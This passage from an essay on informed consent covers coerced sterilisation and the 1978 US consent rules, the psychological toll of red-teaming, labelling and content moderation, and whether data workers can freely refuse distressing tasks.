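The same report describes a different failure of consent. For six school years from 1967, researchers from a University of California foundation tested treatments for trachoma, an eye infection, on children at three boarding schools for Native Americans, but asked parents for permission only in the last year. Before that, the foundation had thought it unnecessary because the Indian Health Service acted as the children's legal guardian during term. GAO judged that the drugs were safe, but the foundation had still let an institution consent for children whose parents could have been asked.

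Other places did better. GAO's *Observations on HEW's Controls over Sterilizations in Region III* (1978) reported that the controls in Pennsylvania seemed to be working and that auditors had found no flagrant abuse. It also reported that HEW was lax about checking whether states used proper consent forms.

### The 1978 rules, clause by clause

HEW issued stricter rules in November 1978. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Sterilization of Persons in Federally Assisted Family Planning Projects* (2000) sets them out with the few amendments made since. The table pairs each main clause with the kind of failure it addresses.

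| What the rules require | What had gone wrong |
|---|---|
| The patient is at least 21 and mentally competent. | Surgeons sterilised the Relf sisters at 14 and 12. |
| No one sterilises a person held in a prison or staying in a mental hospital. | Virginia made sterilisation a condition of Carrie Buck's release. |
| At least 30 days pass between consent and the operation. | Doctors in Los Angeles asked women to agree hours before they operated. |
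| Consent expires after 180 days. | A patient may change her mind while an old signature stays on file. |
| Staff explain aloud what the operation involves, its risks and benefits, the alternatives, and that it is irreversible. | Dolores Madrigal signed after hearing that surgeons could easily reverse it. |
| An interpreter helps any patient who does not understand the language of the form or of the person taking consent. | Women who read only Spanish signed forms in English. |
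| No one takes consent during labour, around an abortion, or while alcohol or drugs affect the patient's awareness. | Jovita Rivera signed while groggy from anaesthetic. |
| Staff say, and the form states at the top, that refusing will cost the patient no federal benefits. | Dr Pierce threatened to have Mrs Walker taken off welfare. |
| The person who takes consent and the surgeon both sign to certify what they told the patient. | Indian Health Service files did not show what anyone had explained. |

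The 30-day wait is the most intrusive of these clauses and has the most complicated exceptions. A surgeon can sterilise a patient during emergency abdominal surgery if she consented at least 72 hours earlier. The same applies if her baby arrives early, provided that she signed at least 30 days before her due date. Suppose a woman is due on 1 June and wants the operation straight after the birth. If she signs on 20 April and gives birth on 10 May, the surgeon can go ahead after only 20 days. If she signs on 10 May and gives birth on her due date, 22 days have passed, but the surgeon has to refuse and she must come back for a separate operation.

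The wait gives a patient time to think away from the person who asked her. It also makes some of the other clauses harder to evade. A doctor who pressures a woman into signing during labour has broken the rules, but he gains nothing if he can't operate for another month. Shortly before the operation, the surgeon has to explain everything again, including that she can refuse without losing benefits, so she has at least two chances to say no, a month apart.

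Two of the clauses protect people by taking the decision away from them. A 20-year-old with three children who is certain she wants no more cannot have a federally funded sterilisation, and neither can a 40-year-old prisoner. This follows part of Gesell's reasoning, since he too would not let anyone consent on behalf of a person who could not. But he never said that a competent woman of 20 was incapable of deciding, and the rules contain no such claim. Her consent is not accepted because a fixed age is easier to check than a doctor's opinion of her maturity. Likewise, some prisoners could surely choose freely, but a prison doctor cannot reliably tell which ones.

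Smaller provisions in the 1978 rules close specific loopholes. Clinics must follow state and local laws on consent, except any law that requires a husband's agreement. Rebecca Figueroa, one of the women in Los Angeles, said that a nurse kept interrupting her telephone call to her husband and told him that she had decided to be sterilised, when she had not. He also signed the form, after the operation. Under the rules, a husband's signature has no legal weight. The rules also forbid surgeons to remove a woman's womb solely to sterilise her. If a surgeon removes it for another reason, someone must first tell her that she will not be able to have children, and she must sign to confirm that she was told.

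The rules forbid clinics from threatening a woman's benefits, but not from offering her money or other rewards. International guidance is stricter on this point. In 2014 the World Health Organization, the UN Human Rights Office and five other UN agencies issued a joint statement on involuntary sterilisation. *Contemporary human rights violations in female sterilization care* (Woskie and Roseman, 2025) explains that the statement treats sterilisation as coerced if someone used financial incentives, misinformation or intimidation to bring it about. The statement also rejects medical emergency as an excuse when the purpose is to prevent a future pregnancy. On this view, a woman's consent can be invalid because of what she was offered, even if she knew all the facts, faced no threat and signed willingly.

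### Did the rules work?

No one has counted how many coerced sterilisations the rules prevented, because researchers don't know how many took place before 1978 or how many have taken place since. The available evidence covers how common sterilisation is overall, and cases where the rules either failed to protect someone or stopped a woman from having an operation she wanted.

*Reduced health insurance payments for hospital births had a bigger impact* (Turner, 2026) describes an attempt to estimate what would have happened without the *Relf* case and the rules that followed it. Turner and a health economist compared the United States with countries where sterilisation had followed a similar trend. The share of American women who had been sterilised rose from about 5 per cent in 1970 to about 13 per cent in 1975. The rise paused briefly after the ruling and then continued, and by 1990 nearly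 a quarter of married women aged 15 to 49 had been sterilised. The researchers saw no meaningful change among younger Black women in the South, the group most at risk of abuse. They found the first national decline in the 1990s, after insurers began to pay hospitals a fixed sum for each birth. Hospitals sent mothers home sooner, often after one night, which left less time for the operation.

This finding is weaker evidence against the consent rules than it seems. The rules were meant to stop only unwanted operations, so even if they had worked perfectly, the total could have risen as demand grew. The fall in the 1990s was not progress if the women who went home early had wanted the operation. The share of women who have ever been sterilised also changes slowly, because a woman sterilised at 30 stays in the figures for almost twenty years. The yearly rate of new operations peaked much earlier,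 in the mid-1970s, according to Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Sterilization Rates Among Women Rose After Supreme Court Abortion Ruling*. The rules were introduced at about that time, but Columbia links the decline to the spread of effective reversible contraceptives.

Turner's result for young Black women in the South is more troubling. If doctors had been coercing large numbers of them and the rules had stopped it, their sterilisation rate should have fallen compared with everyone else's, but it didn't. Perhaps coercion had been rarer than people feared, or perhaps it continued and doctors only documented consent more carefully. Coercion may also have fallen while more women chose the operation, which would have hidden the improvement.

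Abuse did not stop altogether. *Contraception need and available services among incarcerated women in the United States* reports that 148 prisoners in California were sterilised without the required approval between 2006 and 2010. Some of the women later said they had felt pressured. The 1978 rules forbid sterilising prisoners, but only in programmes that receive federal money, so a prison that pays for the operation some other way does not have to follow them. The American gynaecologists' college thinks doctors should hardly ever sterilise a prisoner, and then only if she has had access to long-acting reversible contraception and there is good evidence that she asked for sterilisation before she went to prison. It also wants prisons to reconsider outright bans, since some women want the operation and may be unable to get it after their release.

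In 2020 women at an immigration detention centre in Georgia alleged that they had undergone gynaecological surgery without informed consent. One of them, Ms Castaneda-Reyes, said that she expected an operation to remove an ovarian cyst, and that when she arrived someone handed her an electronic tablet and a stylus and told her to sign, with no explanation. Others said they were told they would die without surgery. Woskie and Roseman use the case to argue that a patient's signature should not count as consent if she did not have the basic information. They also think investigators rely too heavily on lawsuits to find coercion, because a woman who does not know she was misinformed will not sue. They would rather survey patients about what their doctors told them.

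The drawbacks of the rules are easier to see. Women whose births are paid for by Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people on low incomes, have to wait 30 days, while privately insured women do not. *Updated recommendations for updating the federal sterilization consent policy and process*, a letter to federal officials from the Coalition to Expand Contraceptive Access (2023), lists problems with the process. Some women ask too late in pregnancy. Others sign in time, but the form is not at the hospital when they give birth. A woman who then has to come back may find that her Medicaid cover has ended.

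Chesnokova and colleagues studied women who had given birth after an unwanted pregnancy, many of whom presumably did not want another. After adjusting for other differences between the women, they found that the odds of being sterilised soon after the birth were 56 per cent lower for those on Medicaid than for those with private insurance, Contemporary OB/GYN (2024) reported. The study can't show how much of that gap is due to Medicaid's waiting period, because women on Medicaid also tend to use different hospitals and may differ in how often they want sterilisation.

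A second study reported in Contemporary OB/GYN followed women who had asked for sterilisation during a caesarean. Of the 97 who did not get it, only ten missed out because of a surgical complication. Fifteen of the 97 became pregnant again during the study, and all fifteen were on Medicaid, though these numbers are small.

This doesn't show that the wait does more harm than good. Researchers can count the women who asked for the operation and did not get it, but not the women who would have given in to a doctor in the delivery room and who went home unsterilised because he knew he would have to wait a month. Still, the burden falls entirely on poor women. The rules were written to protect them from being treated worse than other patients, but also make it harder for them than for other patients to get an operation they have chosen.

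When the government asked for comments on the consent form in 2022, one of the few things people agreed on was that it should be easier to read. The notice at the top states that the patient's decision "not to be sterilized will not result in the withdrawal or withholding" of benefits. A tired or frightened reader has to work through two negatives and two near-synonyms to learn that she will keep her benefits if she says no. The version printed in 2000 also listed "A.F.D.C." among the benefits she would keep, although Congress had abolished that welfare programme four years earlier. The oral explanation is supposed to make up for a form that is hard to understand, but it can do so only if the person giving it does more than read the form aloud.

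The coalition wants the government to lower the minimum age to 18, let women consent at the time of an abortion, extend the life of the form to a year and shorten the wait to 72 hours, as it was in 1974. As of June 2026, none of these changes had been made to the main federal rule, listed in the eCFR as *Sterilization of a mentally competent individual aged 21 or older*. A three-day wait would be enough to stop a doctor from getting a signature in the delivery room and operating the same night, which was the worst of what happened in Los Angeles. It would give much less protection to a woman like Mrs Waters, whose doctor had months of appointments to pressure her, though 30 days would not have helped her much either because she needed another doctor more than extra time.

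The coalition doubts that changing the form and the timetable will achieve much alone, and some of the people it consulted feared that the changes could increase coercion. So it also asks for quick surveys of patients, during the wait or after the operation, and for a national database of doctors reported for misconduct, with a process for investigating the reports and removing doctors who have violated patients' rights. GAO's auditors could have begun such surveys in 1976 by interviewing the women whose files they read, but they did not.

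## How much harm does exposure do to red-teamers and data labellers?

A clinician seeking a woman's consent to sterilisation can tell her with certainty that the operation is permanent, but an employer who wants to warn a red-teamer knows far less about the possible harm. Few researchers have measured how red-teaming affects people, and most of the evidence about lasting illness comes from content moderators. Even for moderators, there are only a few recent studies and little agreement about what to measure, according to *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025).

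### Forty-five minutes of red-teaming

The most careful measurements come from Kim and colleagues, whose 20 participants tried to make chatbots repeat the prejudice they themselves faced for having attended universities outside Seoul. The attacks took up only 45 minutes of each session. The researchers turned away any applicant who reported even one sign of hyperarousal, such as disturbed sleep or being constantly on guard. At the start of the session they went through the consent form aloud, and only people who agreed again could continue. Participants could pause or stop at any point and still receive full pay, and one asked to stop ten minutes early. Researchers trained in counselling psychology watched for signs of distress and were ready to end the session. Afterwards, participants did a short breathing exercise and an interview. The researchers then explained the purpose of the study,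 told them that discomfort was a normal reaction and gave them details of free counselling.

Even with all this protection, participants felt worse afterwards. They rated their distress from 0 to 100 before and after the task, and the ratings rose with an effect size (d) of 1.08. Here, d is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, which measures how much the changes varied from person to person. Researchers usually call a d of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. If the changes follow a bell curve, a d of 1.08 means about 86 per cent of people were more distressed after the task than before.

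A large d here means that the task upset people fairly consistently. It doesn't measure how much more distressed they were. If everyone's rating rose by between 3 and 7 points out of 100, d would be enormous, though nobody would be much more distressed.

Negative affect, a score for unpleasant feelings such as fear, rose by almost as much (d about 1.0), while positive affect stayed the same. Participants also became more conscious of the stigma attached to their universities. Their collective self-esteem (how they valued their group and thought others valued it) fell (d about 0.5), but their individual self-esteem did not change significantly. The fall in collective self-esteem is the least certain of these results because it only just reached statistical significance, and the researchers made about ten comparisons, so one result that strong could easily have occurred by chance.

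Five of the 20 participants reacted badly enough that the researchers recommended follow-up support. One had a pounding heart and began to accept the chatbot's insults without arguing. Two felt hurt and tense, and felt that their future might not turn out well. Others felt drained or ashamed. The chatbot's apparent authority made this worse for some participants, who took its replies as a summary of what everyone secretly thought. One said it felt "like the whole world is speaking to me".

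Yet most participants viewed the session positively and said they would do it again, and 14 of them thought 45 minutes was too short. Many said they had gained a sense of agency. They had always used chatbots as helpers, but now they had seen how easily one could be manipulated and felt they were protecting other people like themselves. One participant found the replies hurtful but was proud of completing a successful attack. An employer therefore can't treat enthusiasm as proof that the work does no harm.

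The study had no control group, such as people who spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot to make harmless mistakes, so we can't tell how much of the distress came from the prejudice and how much from doing a difficult, unfamiliar task while researchers recorded it. With only 20 participants, the estimate is also imprecise, and the true d could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5 to 1.6. Participants filled in the second set of questionnaires straight after the task. None of them reported lasting distress to the researchers, but there were no later questionnaires.

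It is also hard to say whether the result is too high or too low for red-teamers in general. The researchers had screened out the people most likely to react badly, and the participants read snobbish text for less than an hour, which is mild compared with what some red-teamers see. But the insults were aimed at a group the participants belonged to, and someone outside that group might not have been bothered by them.

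In *No Evidence of Protection*, McDonough, Lewitzka and colleagues (2026) paid 202 people three dollars each to look at 32 pictures online and decide which ones broke Facebook's rules. Half clearly did, including some of dead bodies. Average anxiety rose from 9.3 to 14.3 on a scale from 6 to 24. Participants then read an unrelated article for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the pictures came back to mind. They pressed it almost ten times on average, though about a quarter of them never did. Telling people to look out for unwanted memories probably produces some of them, and this study had no unexposed group either. But it had ten times as many participants as the Korean study and also found short-term distress, which makes that distress hard to dismiss as a fluke.

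### Does playing the attacker do a different kind of harm?

A red-teamer has to provoke the kind of material that a moderator only looks at. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) argues that a good red-teamer needs "an antagonistic imagination", and that this brings its own psychological problems. Pendse and colleagues develop the idea, arguing that people suffer moral injury partly because of what their actions seem to reveal about them. A red-teamer who has coaxed a racist rant out of a chatbot may start to wonder why she is so good at it, whereas a moderator who sees such a rant can think badly of whoever wrote it.

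Pendse and colleagues support this with comparisons from other kinds of work. American veterans who had killed someone in war had more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for their exposure to violence. This is good evidence that doing something terrible can injure a person in a way that seeing it does not. But those veterans had killed real people, whereas a red-teamer knows that nobody has been hurt and that the purpose of her work is to help developers fix the model.

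Actors are a closer match, because they also pretend. Some who played patients with depression or advancing cancer, so that medical trainees could practise on them, began to have similar symptoms in daily life. Other actors have had nightmares about their characters' traumas or mistaken the characters' thoughts for their own. But these accounts cover only people who were affected, so we can't use them to estimate how many actors play disturbing roles without harm. An actor may also live with one character for months, while a red-teamer may drop a persona after a few prompts.

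The closest comparison is a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment. Participants had to give electric shocks to a computer-generated woman whenever she made a mistake in a memory test. They knew she wasn't real, but their bodies still showed signs of stress. Those who communicated with her only through text, as most red-teamers do with a chatbot, reacted less strongly but still measurably. So knowing that the other party is a machine does not fully protect people. But the experiment measured stress during the task, not lasting guilt or shame. The participants were also hurting the woman they were dealing with, whereas a red-teamer is usually getting the chatbot to write something that would hurt somebody else.

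There is less direct evidence from red-teamers, but some of it fits the theory well. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) interviewed 22 people who worked with harmful content, seven of whom did red-teaming. One described reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talked there and bringing that language back to the team. The researchers concluded that the better someone was at red-teaming, the worse they could feel about themselves for what they had made the model produce. Another interviewee preferred to work from a ready-made list of prompts because it was reassuring to think "I didn't come up with this". This suggests that red-teamers can be distressed by having written a prompt as well as by seeing the output.

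In the Korean study, one participant hesitated to write prompts that went against her own values, and felt a bit guilty about passing off other people's experiences as her own. Another was angry at having succeeded "too well". A third felt relieved when the chatbot refused and told her, in effect, that the prejudice was wrong. A participant who failed repeatedly also suffered, because each attempt meant asking a chatbot to agree that he was inferior. The statistics are less clear. Participants who found the task more frustrating had larger rises in negative affect, and those who put in more effort tended to lose more individual self-esteem, but Kim and colleagues do not report that people felt worse the more often they succeeded.

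Researchers could test the theory fairly easily by asking one group to attack a model and a second group to read the resulting conversations, then comparing the two groups' guilt and distress over the following weeks. Neither Kim's team nor Zhang's did this. Until someone does, it is reasonable to believe that playing the attacker adds to the harm of watching, but nobody knows how much.

### What working red-teamers and labellers report

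Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 67 workers in the summer of 2023. On average, they rated their sleep between "fair" and "good", and they rarely had nightmares, flashbacks or intrusive thoughts. Sleep was worse among those who spent more hours a week with harmful material, and worse still among those who worked with it for long stretches without a break. In written answers and interviews, some described effects that lasted well beyond working hours. One could no longer watch programmes or listen to podcasts involving violence or crimes against children. Another said the job was "scarring" their brain "for money".

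Pendse and colleagues cite this study, along with press reports, to show that red-teamers are "currently experiencing traumatic distress". Some surely are, but the survey doesn't show that such distress is common among red-teamers. Only nine of the 67 respondents did any red-teaming, so the averages mostly describe moderators and labellers. Those nine typically worked with harmful content for 15 hours a week, in stretches of about an hour and a half, while most of the sample did so for 30 to 40 hours.

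The red-teamers interviewed for *Organization Matters* found images and video much harder than text, especially when they had to label graphic or pornographic material for training. One compared the labelling to being a subject in a psychological experiment for an hour or two. Some felt guilty about what their colleagues had to go through, and one spoke of "contributing to the mental harm" of the others. Men on one team who said they were uncomfortable either moved to other work or left. Such departures are a problem for nearly all research on the subject, because a survey of people still in the job misses those who could not stand it.

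The positive results come from *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Anthropic's account of its work with 324 crowdworkers. According to the paper, Anthropic clearly warned workers about the content and told them to attempt only attacks within their own tolerance for risk. It also measured their moods with standard questionnaires. Workers generally enjoyed the task, and one wrote, "These tasks are so fun, thank you".

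Pendse and colleagues take this to mean that the workers felt positive about red-teaming, but the survey covered a different task, reviewing finished conversations, so it can't show how they felt about making the attacks. At first Anthropic sent the survey after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations, so anyone who hated the work and gave up early might never have received it. Crowdworkers who hope for more paid tasks also have a reason to sound happy, and one of the comments was an offer to do more.

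Two older surveys of people who label text used nearly the same question but got very different results. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), 62 per cent of the people who rated toxic text said it affected their well-being more than similar work without such text, and about half of those said "much more". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (2022), 13 of 209 raters (6 per cent) reported a worse effect than from similar work.

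Part of the gap arises because the 2021 raters usually answered the question several times, and the researchers used each person's worst answer. The material probably differed too. The 2021 raters were judging toxic language, whereas in two early trials for the 2022 project, 120 people tried to provoke a chatbot into breaking its rules, and all but 14 said they had seen no harmful language. Someone's risk depends much more on the material they see than on whether their job title is "data labeller" or "red-teamer".

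Neither survey measured illness, and newer research has not filled that gap for crowdworkers, who may need it most. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) points out that studies of how to support people who work with harmful content concentrate on full-time moderators. Crowdworkers increasingly do similar tasks, often with little or no warning, and are less likely to have a human resources department or any mental health care through work.

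### How often does the work cause lasting illness?

Content moderators have done similar work for longer and in larger numbers, so surveys of them are the best available evidence on lasting illness. This evidence is indirect because, unlike red-teamers, moderators don't provoke the material they see, and many see far more of it.

One widely cited figure is wrong. Pendse and colleagues write that "only 93.1%" of 188 surveyed moderators had moderate to severe distress. The original paper, *Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing*, gives 34.6 per cent. It also reports that 6.9 per cent scored in the healthy range, so the 93.1 per cent must be everyone else, including people with low or mild distress. The correct figure is still high, and nearly half of the moderators had scores associated with clinical depression.

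Respondents to the first survey had found it through social media, professional networks and colleagues, and people who were suffering may have been more willing to answer. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, largely avoided this problem by surveying a single company that employed about 200 moderators, 160 of whom replied. Of these, 24.4 per cent had moderate to severe distress, a lower share than in the first survey, and a third had scores associated with depression. Self-selection may explain some of the difference in distress, but the second group was also younger, more often male and mostly in Asia.

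In both surveys, moderators who saw distressing content every day were more distressed than those who saw it less than once a month. In the first survey, this link disappeared once the researchers allowed for whether people had supportive colleagues, received feedback about how their work helped users, and felt bad about taking breaks. Good working conditions may protect moderators from the content's effects, or people who are already distressed may feel less supported and guiltier about resting. Because participants were questioned only once, the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

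These surveys measured general distress rather than post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), an illness in which a person keeps reliving a traumatic event, avoids reminders of it and stays on edge. Under the American psychiatric manual, images on a screen can count as a cause of PTSD only if the person has to see them for work. In *I've Seen Enough*, Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) looked for PTSD and other conditions in 166 moderators recruited through contractors abroad, mainly in Asia and Latin America, and in 45 tech workers around Seattle. Of the Seattle workers, 19 were moderators and 26 labelled data or did customer support, in jobs where they did not expect to see anything distressing. Everyone filled in questionnaires, and the Seattle group also had clinical interviews.

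| | Moderators abroad (166) | Seattle moderators (19) | Seattle labellers and support staff (26) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above the questionnaire cut-off for PTSD | 25.9% | 26.3% | 15.4% |
| PTSD found at interview | no interview | 5.3% | 0% |
| Above the questionnaire cut-off for depression | 48.5% | 42.1% | 30.8% |
| Current mood disorder found at interview | no interview | 15.8% | 0% |
| Hazardous drinking (questionnaire) | 18.3% | 10.5% | 38.5% |

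The questionnaire suggested that five of the 19 Seattle moderators probably had PTSD, and the interviewers diagnosed it in one of them. The same questionnaire flagged about 15 per cent of people whose jobs were not supposed to involve distressing content. So if a quarter of moderators are reported to "have PTSD", it is worth checking whether a clinician examined them. But one case in 19 is not reassuring, because with so small a sample the true rate could be anywhere from well under 1 per cent to about 26 per cent.

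Other headline figures from this study also need careful reading. Gauthier and colleagues report that moderators were eight times as likely as the comparison group to have a current mood disorder, but that ratio is based on three cases among the moderators and none in the comparison group. They also report a large difference in PTSD severity at interview (d = 1.5), but the moderators averaged only 5.6 out of a possible 80. The comparison group averaged almost zero, apparently because interviewers rated these symptoms only in people who had been through a qualifying trauma, and only one of its 26 members had.

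More than half of the Seattle moderators had had major depression at some point in their lives, roughly twice the rate in the comparison group. But nobody had assessed them before they started moderating, so the study can't show whether the depression began before the work did. At the follow-up three months later, the two groups no longer differed in depression.

The number of hours a day that moderators spent on distressing content did not predict how ill they were. But the study could have missed an effect of longer exposure, since most moderators spent four hours a day or less on this content, possibly because their employers set limits.

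The work can make a person seriously ill. Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues (2024), in *Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation*, describe a moderator with PTSD whom they saw at a hospital in Barcelona, and others have brought lawsuits over similar injuries. A case report can't show how often this happens, and no study has yet established a rate for red-teamers.

### What an employer can truthfully disclose

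An employer can fairly tell new red-teamers that many people feel worse right after a session, and that unpleasant images may come back to them later. Both effects are likely enough to mention even to someone who will do the work for an hour. The warning should be more specific if the job involves attacks on a group the person belongs to, or any images or video.

The risk of lasting illness is harder to describe. The surgeon who had to warn the hairdresser with the bad back about nerve damage could tell him the risk was 1 in 1,000. An employer who gave a red-teamer a figure like that for PTSD would be making it up. The employer can truthfully say that some people who do similar work have become seriously ill, and that nobody knows how often red-teaming has this effect. That is very different from saying the risk is low, and the difference might well matter to someone who has other job offers.

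An employer also can't predict how a particular person will react. Among the moderators whom Spence and DeMarco surveyed, half of the 89 who had previously worked in customer support said that their well-being had improved since becoming moderators. In the study by Gauthier and colleagues, the best predictor of later symptoms was how often people had gloomy thoughts about themselves and their future, such as "I'm a loser", which predicted both depression and post-traumatic symptoms three months later. The frequency of these thoughts may help a worker notice when she is getting into trouble, but it is too rough a guide for an employer to assure an applicant that she will be fine.

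Employers should also be careful about promising protection. Pendse and colleagues pass on a tip from journalists who handle traumatic footage, to imagine bulletproof glass between oneself and the screen. McDonough and colleagues tested this with 202 participants, giving half of them the instruction and reminders along the way. The pictures came back to mind as often and anxiety rose as much as in the other half, although the memories were somewhat less vivid and intrusive. Anxiety rose more in the 40 people who said the glass had helped them than in the 60 who said it hadn't, perhaps because the most upset people most wanted to believe in it.

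## Can a contractor freely refuse?

Suppose a contractor on an online platform earns $15 an hour rating chatbots' answers to ordinary questions. The platform then offers her $22 an hour to write conversations in which a user talks about harming himself, so that developers can see how a chatbot responds. The offer includes an honest warning about the content, and nobody tells her she has to accept. But she believes that people who turn down work stop getting tasks, so she accepts.

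The contractor has had proper disclosure, but it is less clear that she agreed freely. People may object to offers like this one because of coercion, undue inducement, exploitation or a lack of alternatives. These distinctions matter because a remedy for one problem can be useless against another.

### One offer, four possible problems

Coercion is a threat to make someone worse off unless they agree. If a manager told the contractor to take the self-harm project or get no more work, that would look like coercion. The platform could reply that it never owed her more tasks, so it would be taking nothing from her. This reply has some force, because contractors usually have no right to future tasks, and the philosopher Alan Wertheimer argued that a proposal is a threat only if refusing would leave a person with less than she is entitled to. But refusing a genuine offer would leave her where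 she was before. Without the self-harm project, she would have gone on rating answers at $15 an hour, so if she loses that work by refusing, she is worse off for having been asked.

In this case nobody has threatened the contractor. If she is wrong to believe that refusing would affect her other tasks, she has not been coerced, but she feels the same pressure as if she had been. The platform could relieve that pressure by telling her that it won't, provided that is true. Managers who know what contractors believe, and keep quiet because the belief keeps the project staffed, get most of the benefit they would get from a threat.

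Undue inducement is an offer so attractive that it leads a person to misjudge or ignore a risk. The size of the offer alone doesn't make it undue. The extra $7 an hour is simply a reason to accept if the contractor thinks about how she usually copes with such material and decides the money is worth it. It becomes an undue inducement if it leads her to skip the warning, or to hide a past suicide attempt from a screening questionnaire. Cutting the rate to $15 would remove the temptation, but the platform would then be paying people nothing extra for much nastier work. It would do better to keep the higher rate and give her a night to decide.

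Exploitation means gaining unfairly from a person's weak position. Suppose a platform charges its client $80 for each hour of a contractor's work and pays her only $22 because it knows her rent is due. She may understand everything, agree freely and be glad of the money, and still be exploited. She needs higher pay, not a better consent form. Undue inducement is the opposite concern, that the offer is too generous, so a company that confuses the two may change the pay in the wrong direction.

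Finally, the contractor may have no other work available. Perhaps she has to be at home with a small child, and the self-harm project is the only one running that week. In that case the platform has not threatened her, and it may be paying her fairly, but she still feels she can't say no.

### Does need make consent invalid?

A contractor can validly consent to work she takes because she needs the money. Most people work for that reason, and a nurse who would resign if she won the lottery has still agreed to do her job. Patients often have even less choice. Someone with a burst appendix can have an operation or risk dying, and surgeons rightly treat her consent as valid. If need invalidated consent, poor people could make almost no binding agreements, and protecting the contractor would mean withdrawing an offer she prefers to her other options.

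This argument is right about need, but it leaves out who controls what happens to a person who refuses. The surgeon did not cause the appendicitis and cannot make it worse to punish a patient for saying no. A platform that asks the contractor to write about self-harm also decides whether she gets any other work. That makes it closer to the doctor in South Carolina who threatened a patient's welfare benefits. Consent doesn't mean much unless a person can refuse and still get by. The enslaved women Sims operated on are the extreme case, because they could not even leave. The contractor can leave, but she has to give up all her income from the platform to avoid a small part of the work.

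It is harder to say how much "survivable" should require. If it means that everyone must have enough savings or other income to say no comfortably, no company could meet the standard. A more realistic standard is that whoever makes the offer should not attach any further loss to refusing it. That standard does least for people with the fewest alternatives. If the self-harm project is the only one available, a contractor who declines it earns nothing that week, even though nobody has penalised her. Unemployment benefit might help her more than any promise from the platform.

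### How much do US data workers depend on the work?

The contractor's fear matters more if it is reasonable. The most detailed American evidence on whether it is comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, published in September 2025 by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), part of the Communications Workers of America, and the campaign group TechEquity. Between April and July 2025 they surveyed 160 data workers and interviewed 15 of them.

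The questionnaire circulated on social media and through worker networks, so people with complaints were probably more likely to answer. The published share of independent contractors is also inconsistent, given as 19 per cent of respondents in one place and 23 per cent in another. Either way, most respondents were employees, many at outsourcing companies such as Telus and GlobalLogic, which work for the big technology firms.

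The median respondent earned $15 an hour for 29 paid hours a week, or $22,620 a year. A quarter relied on public assistance, and 22 per cent had been homeless at some point because they could not afford housing. Independent contractors had a higher median wage, about $20.50 an hour, but in the United States they have no right to the minimum wage, overtime or workers' compensation insurance.

Not everyone who does this work depends on it. AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers* describes John, from Brighton, England, who wanted extra money before starting a PhD in literature and saw an advertisement for Outlier, a platform owned by Scale AI, an American company that supplies training data to AI developers. Someone like him can probably turn down an unpleasant project more easily than a parent with no other income. In the American survey, 45 per cent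 of respondents had no other job.

Access to the work was also unreliable. Two-thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and only 30 per cent received any pay for time without tasks. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found that 31 per cent of respondents had been suspended, often after an automated system flagged them for missing a target. Of those suspended, 88 per cent received no pay during the suspension. One former Outlier worker lost access for three months. Support staff sent what looked like a template reply, and the worker regained access only because a manager they knew took up the case.

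This shows why the contractor might expect companies to punish her for refusing distressing material, though not that they do. If her tasks stop a week after she declines the self-harm project, she cannot tell whether the platform is punishing her, its software has flagged her by mistake or the client has run out of work.

### Consent forms that workers have to sign

Seventy per cent of respondents said their employers had asked them to sign a consent form for sensitive content. A majority said they could opt out or move to another project, but 11 per cent said they would be fired if they did not sign. One worker, employed through a subcontractor on Google projects, handled queues that included suicide, mutilation and the sexual abuse of children. The worker said that when a form eventually arrived, "we were told it was mandatory to sign". A signature that a worker has to give is not consent,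 although the form can still serve as a warning and may be useful to the company in a dispute.

Another worker, at Telus, had seen videos of people dying and of cats being tortured, and worried that after opting out "I might not be working at all" because there would be no other tasks. The worker may not know whether this would be a penalty or a lack of other work. The loss of income would be the same, but the remedy would differ. If Telus was holding back ordinary tasks, it could stop doing so, but if it had none, a promise not to penalise refusals would not help.

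Stopping can be as hard as refusing. The worker on Google projects had to ask a team leader for permission to leave a distressing task. A former Outlier worker described "adversarial probing", another name for red-teaming, in which each task had a two-hour limit and anyone who failed to make the AI model misbehave in that time earned nothing. A red-teamer who felt sick after 100 minutes would have to carry on or lose the pay for all 100. Participants in the Korean red-teaming study could stop at any time and still receive full pay.

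The workers most at risk from the content may also find it hardest to refuse. A third of respondents reported a disability, and some said they needed a job they could do from home. One worker in Texas with complex PTSD, a condition that can follow prolonged trauma, felt unable to complain about the material for fear of being let go. Only 23 per cent of respondents had health insurance through their employer, 62 per cent said their employer offered no mental health support, and only 1 per cent had a time limit on sensitive work.

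When asked what benefits they would like, 63 per cent of respondents chose paid wellness time and only 35 per cent chose the ability to opt out of sensitive content. Perhaps many of them could already opt out, or perhaps people who are short of money see little use in a right to turn down paid work.

### Kenya's data labellers

Wages are lower still in Kenya, where data labellers often earn just a few dollars a day, according to *'AI Is African Intelligence'* (Koebler, 2026). Koebler interviewed Michael Geoffrey Asia, who spent eight hours a day watching pornography and labelling what happened in every frame. Asia then went on to a second job, exchanging sexual messages with strangers while posing as a chatbot. He developed insomnia and PTSD, and his sexual relationship with his wife broke down. He continued for months before giving up the work.

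Asia is now secretary general of the Data Labelers Association, which campaigns for better pay, benefits and mental health services. In WageIndicator's *Data workers and AI*, a member says the work requires no formal education and that companies often claim to pay as much as a nanny earns. The member had expected conditions to improve, but "five years later things were only getting worse", so the workers started the association. People who take a job that requires no qualifications may well have few other options. Better pay would also make it easier to refuse, since someone with a month's wages saved can afford to lose a week's work.

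Some workers find out what the job involves only after they have started. Cockerell (2025), in *In Kenya’s slums, they’re doing our digital dirty work*, describes how James Oyange, at 25, arrived at a Nairobi office block expecting to work in customer service, but the job turned out to be content moderation. By then, refusing meant quitting a job he already had, which is usually harder than turning down an offer.

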